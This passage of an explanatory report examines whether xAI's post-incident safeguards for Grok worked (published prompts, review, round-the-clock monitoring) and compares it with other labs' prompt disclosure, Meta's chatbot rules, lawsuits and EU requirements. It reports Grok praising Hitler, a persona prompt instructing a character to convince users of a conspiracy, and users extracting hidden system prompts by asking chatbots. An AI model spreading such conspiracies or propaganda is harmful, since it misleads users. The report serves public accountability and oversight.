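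*You've Changed* (2025) proposes community-run observatories that would automatically collect and share chatbot answers, so that researchers don't each have to build their own archive. To cover the @grok bot, an observatory would have to post its questions on X, where xAI could recognize the accounts and treat them differently. The observatory could reduce this risk by having many volunteers post from their own accounts.

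## Did the checks introduced afterwards work?

After the May 2025 edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, review every change to them and monitor its answers around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler, and the published prompts didn't contain the instructions that xAI blamed. By September 2026, xAI had not updated the published prompts for almost ten months. Meta kept its revised chatbot rules confidential. Senators, regulators and state attorneys general have put heavy pressure on Meta, but the largest cases concern Instagram and Facebook more than what its chatbots may say.

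### What xAI promised

IT-Online reproduces xAI's three promises. xAI would publish its prompts on GitHub, where people could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make". It would add "additional checks and measures" so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. A team on duty 24 hours a day would respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed. According to a news report collected in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, xAI also promised a changelog, a dated list of changes.

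The first promise, a public repository of prompts, went further than the openness Babuschkin had defended in February. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he was "glad we're keeping the prompts open", but at that time users had to get Grok to print its prompt, which showed them only the text at that moment. A public repository also keeps earlier versions, so readers can see which sentence changed and roughly when. This works only if the company posts every change and the posted text is what the chatbot receives.

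### What the repository showed in July

Some of the July changes were easy for outsiders to track. When xAI stopped Grok 4 from searching the web for its own surname, Willison could link to the exact edit, which told the model that outside sources about its identity "cannot be trusted". He noticed when xAI later added the words "even when asked". Nobody outside xAI could have tracked an instruction this closely in February.

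The repository was much less useful for explaining the Hitler posts. Just after Grok 4 came out, Willison guessed that the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were "the root of the problem", in a post collected in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. Two days later, xAI blamed different instructions, which it had never put in the repository. Willison's guess was sensible, but he had no way of knowing that the published text was incomplete.

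Willison concluded that xAI's manual updates were "clearly not adequate for the job" and that the repository should update itself whenever the company released a new prompt. Employees would then not have to remember to post changes, but this might not have helped on July 7. The retired instructions came in through other software, so an automatic copy of the current prompt file could have left them out too. To reveal such instructions, a company would have to publish the complete text that its software assembles for some sample questions.

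Grok's personas were another gap. Later that summer, 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for characters such as Ani, a romantic companion chatbot. One prompt told its character to be "a crazy conspiracist" and to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, listed what the repository contained:

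- Grok 4 on its website and on X
- Grok 3
- a feature that explains posts on X
- the @grok bot
- text that xAI inserts before the requests of customers who use its API

The personas aren't on the list. The public would particularly want to know about an instruction to persuade people of a conspiracy theory, even if the character is meant as a joke.

A complete set of prompts wouldn't show what the company does through training. The Decoder reported that after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer, and Grok also became more cautious about climate change and Trump's approach to democracy. When someone asked xAI to be open about its other ways of controlling Grok, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". xAI's three promises in May didn't cover those methods.

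### Ten months without an update

In late October 2025, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt repository was last updated on September 2. The company updated it at least once more, on November 18, the day after the release of Grok 4.1. A later copy of the page, which covers activity up to September 10, 2026, shows no further updates to the prompts in the 296 days after November 18.

The company was still using GitHub, where it updated the code for X's recommendation algorithm and for its coding agent on September 10. It also released four new versions of Grok during the gap: 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6.

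Grok's live prompts probably no longer match the published ones. xAI changed the published wording at least four times in ten days in July 2025, so it would be surprising if the live prompts had then stayed the same for ten months and four models. It is possible, though, since code can fill in a new model's name without anyone editing the wording. An outsider could test this by getting Grok to print its current prompt several times and comparing the results with the repository.

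That test works only if the model reveals its prompt when asked, which is uncertain. Willison later added that Grok 4 Heavy's apparent refusal to show its prompt might have been a display fault, because the prompt contains formatting marks that the screen failed to show. Another user got the model to output a text, but Willison thought it might have been the ordinary Grok 4's prompt, found through a search.

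The promised public feedback process has worked no better. Between October 2025 and September 2026, the number of open issues (comments or complaints that nobody has closed) rose from 46 to 66, and open proposals to change the text rose from 25 to 27. Anyone can post, so some may be jokes or spam, but no serious comment sent after November 18 has led to a published change.

The gap makes Grok's later behavior harder to judge. In early 2026, Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as less "woke" than its rivals. The repository could have helped readers check whether xAI had given the model a new political instruction, but its newest text was older than the model.

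xAI did publish other instructions in 2026. It released the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, in July, after a researcher reported that the tool was uploading users' files. Willison, in *13 posts tagged “xai”*, describes exploring that code, which includes the agent's system prompts. Programmers can inspect what xAI tells this tool, but it is a separate product from the bot that answers political questions on X.

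### Was xAI the first to publish?

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic began publishing the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps in August 2024, nine months before the May release. Neowin (2025) was therefore wrong to describe that release as the first time a leading AI company had made such prompts public. Anthropic's archive now goes back to prompts from July 2024.

Publication practice still differs widely:

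| Company | Instructions it publishes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Prompts for Grok, the @grok bot and API requests | The instructions blamed in July 2025; no updates from November 2025 to at least September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Prompts for Claude's website and apps, with a log of changes | Descriptions of the tools Claude can use; prompts for the API |
| OpenAI | The Model Spec, its general rules for its models | ChatGPT's system prompts |
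| Google | None for its leading models | Gemini's system prompts |
| Meta | None for its own assistant | Meta AI's system prompts and the content standards |

In November 2025, xAI's published prompts nominally had the broadest coverage, because they included text that the company adds to API requests. OpenAI also adds such text but doesn't publish it. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, and it answered correctly although he had not supplied the date. Another user extracted what appeared to be the hidden prompt, which included a wordiness setting of 3 out of 10. Willison wanted official documentation because developers who pay for the model can't fully control it without knowing what other instructions it receives.

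By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. Five months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had written that xAI "regularly releases the full text". Willison may have overlooked xAI's repository or decided that it no longer counted. The institute's description was too generous, because in July 2025 xAI had blamed instructions that were missing from the published text.

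Anthropic's archive contains an example of why publication is useful. In June 2026, the company suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, which the government lifted at the end of the month. Anthropic later added a paragraph to the prompt for Claude Opus 5 telling Claude to confirm these events and to give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". Because Anthropic was involved in the dispute, a reader could suspect it of telling its chatbot to take the company's side, and can check the published wording. As with xAI's archive, however, readers have to trust that the published text is complete.

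If ChatGPT began to favor one politician, critics could point to a general rule in the Model Spec that it had broken, but they couldn't look up the sentence in its prompt that caused the change. A published prompt would let them find that sentence, though it might not explain the company's aims. Users can sometimes get an unpublished prompt by asking the chatbot. In July 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT's study mode for its prompt in several ways and got the same text each time, which made it likely to be genuine.

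In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that anyone could download the weights of Meta's leading models and run them with their own prompt. Meta did not disclose the prompt for the version it hosted itself, so a parent whose child used Meta AI on Instagram had no way to read the instructions Meta had given the chatbot.

### A review that may have missed the code

The second promise is harder to test because xAI has never described the additional checks. In its July statement, xAI didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the update that brought back the retired instructions.

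xAI's promise also covered only "the prompt", which employees would not be able to modify without review. The July update changed other software, so the company could have kept its promise and still sent the bot instructions that no reviewer had read. Such a check has to cover every route by which text reaches the model, including search instructions and the code that assembles the model's input.

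xAI didn't blame an employee for bypassing review in July, as it had in May. This is what one would expect if the new checks were working. It is also what one would expect if such edits are simply rare, since the company had disclosed only two.

The promise is even harder to check because the public repository is out of date. If xAI published each change when it went live, outsiders could ask who had approved a suspicious line. Without current prompts, a new edit could stay in place until somebody noticed strange answers or persuaded Grok to print its instructions. The public edit history is also limited evidence of review. xAI posts changes by hand, so the posting date may differ from the date a change reached users, and the person who posted it may not be the person who approved it.

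### Sixteen hours of round-the-clock monitoring

xAI's monitoring team was supposed to help "if all other measures fail". In July the other measures failed, and the faulty update stayed live from about 11 p.m. until 3 p.m. the next day, although staff noticed bad answers that morning, according to the statement Engadget quotes.

The statement doesn't give the time that morning when staff noticed the problem, but any time would reflect poorly on a team on duty all night. If it was 6 a.m., they took seven hours to notice the problem and another nine to stop it. If it was noon, they took 13 hours to notice and three to stop it. The worst replies may have come late in that period, which would partly excuse the slow start, but it wouldn't explain why xAI kept the bot running for hours after its staff began investigating.

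It was reasonable that finding the cause took time, but the engineers didn't need to know the cause to switch off the bot's replies. Engadget reports that xAI paused the replies in the evening. That may be when the update ended, since 3 p.m. in California is 6 p.m. in New York.

The team may not have been complete yet. In May, xAI said only that it was setting one up, and the July statement doesn't mention the team. Nothing published shows that the team caught the problem before users did.

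The company also took longer than in May to explain publicly what had happened, doing so more than three days after it paused the bot, but the July account was far more detailed. If the extra days went into the tests that produced this detail, the delay was justified, provided the bot was already switched off.

### Senators' letters to Meta

Senator Hawley (2025) opened an investigation into Meta the day after the Reuters stories, before the company had announced any lasting safeguard. He gave Meta until September 19 to produce every version of the content standards, safety tests that mentioned minors, and any material on these risks that staff had prepared for senior leaders. These records could show whether senior leaders knew about the romantic passages before a reporter asked about them.

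His request for the decision trail behind any revision also covered "what changes were actually implemented across products". Meta could quickly delete a sentence from the standards, but a model that contractors had trained under the old version wouldn't change until the company retrained it or added a filter. A senator who received only the new document wouldn't know from it whether any chatbot had stopped flirting with children.

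Markey gave Meta until September 29 to answer his questions about the standards. His letter also gives evidence that such requests can achieve little. In 2023 he urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, and he writes that the company disregarded this. After his inquiry, Meta confirmed that it used teenagers' conversations to train its AI, but by his account it ignored his question about whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on young users.

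Meta blocked teenagers from its AI characters in January 2026, more than two years after Markey's first letter. This was only part of what he had asked for. The New Mexico trial was also about to begin, so the senators may not have prompted the change.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, approve the characters and limit harm to children. The inquiry directly covers chatbot rules, and the companies have to answer, which a senator's letter can't require. But the commission uses orders of this kind to study an industry, so the answers might not become public or lead to a case against anyone.

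### What the lawsuits reached

The New Mexico case revealed more of the record of how Meta made its decisions than any safeguard the company has published, but the jury's March 2026 verdict was not mainly about chatbot rules.

A larger trial began in a California federal court in August. Four states accused Meta of deliberately designing Instagram and Facebook to hook children, and they wanted billions of dollars and fundamental changes to both apps, according to ABC News' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026). Meta's lawyer said the company takes children's mental health seriously. The states' claims about how the apps keep young people scrolling have little to do with which chatbot responses a contractor may accept.

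Meta reached a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states the same month. Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal* describes reforms to Facebook and Instagram and predicts that the deal will become a benchmark for other social media companies. The article's summary doesn't mention chatbots. Meta's AI characters run inside these apps, so stricter age checks or limits on teenagers' accounts could affect who can talk to them. But a redesigned feed wouldn't stop Meta from adding another bad example to its content standards or require anyone outside the company to read those standards.

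A settlement also has to be enforced, and Meta's record on announced protections is disputed. In September 2025, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar and four advocacy groups published an evaluation of 47 of Instagram's 53 safety features for teenagers. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, one of the groups, told the Associated Press that 60% were either unavailable or didn't work as advertised. Meta called the findings "misleading". The evaluation wasn't about chatbot rules, and Béjar and the groups are critics of the company, but it is still a reason for independent tests of whatever Meta promises about its chatbots, because parents can't tell from an announcement whether a feature works.

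### Would the law require disclosure?

The most direct rule on system prompts is in the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 7.1 of the code's safety chapter, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to report how they intend a model to behave. The report must include the system prompt, the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse requests.

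This is close to what critics of xAI and Meta were asking for. But the report goes to the EU's AI Office rather than to the public, and the measure itself contains no duty to submit each later edit. It also speaks of "the system prompt" as if a model had only one, whereas Grok had different prompts for its website, for X and for API customers. Here is how the measure might have applied to the events of 2025 if it had already been in force:

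| Change | What the report would probably have contained |
|---|---|
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump | The prompt from the release of Grok 3 days earlier, without the new line |
| Grok brings up South Africa | The approved prompt, since xAI says that nobody authorized the edit |
| xAI's new lines on media bias and political incorrectness | The new lines, if xAI had updated the report |
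| Retired instructions return to the @grok bot | The current prompt, without the old lines |
| Meta's standards permit romance with minors | General principles, but not necessarily the examples of acceptable replies |
| Meta's chatbots may not advise teenagers on sexual health | Sexual health, if Meta listed it as a topic for refusal |

The measure works best for a decision that a company has made openly and expects to keep. It would have been weakest against the two edits that xAI blamed on employees and against the July accident, because a report written before a release can't include a line that appears later. It could still have helped investigators by giving them an official version to compare with the live one.

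Signing is also optional. In July 2025, Meta said it would not sign the code, and xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter contains Measure 7.1, so xAI accepted the duty. The AI Act still applies to both companies, but Meta can show in another way that it complies.

Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" applies to the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies and the military now use Grok, so the government could ask questions about the version it buys, as any large customer could. The order doesn't require xAI to tell the public when it changes the @grok bot's prompt, or Meta to show anyone its rules for teenagers.
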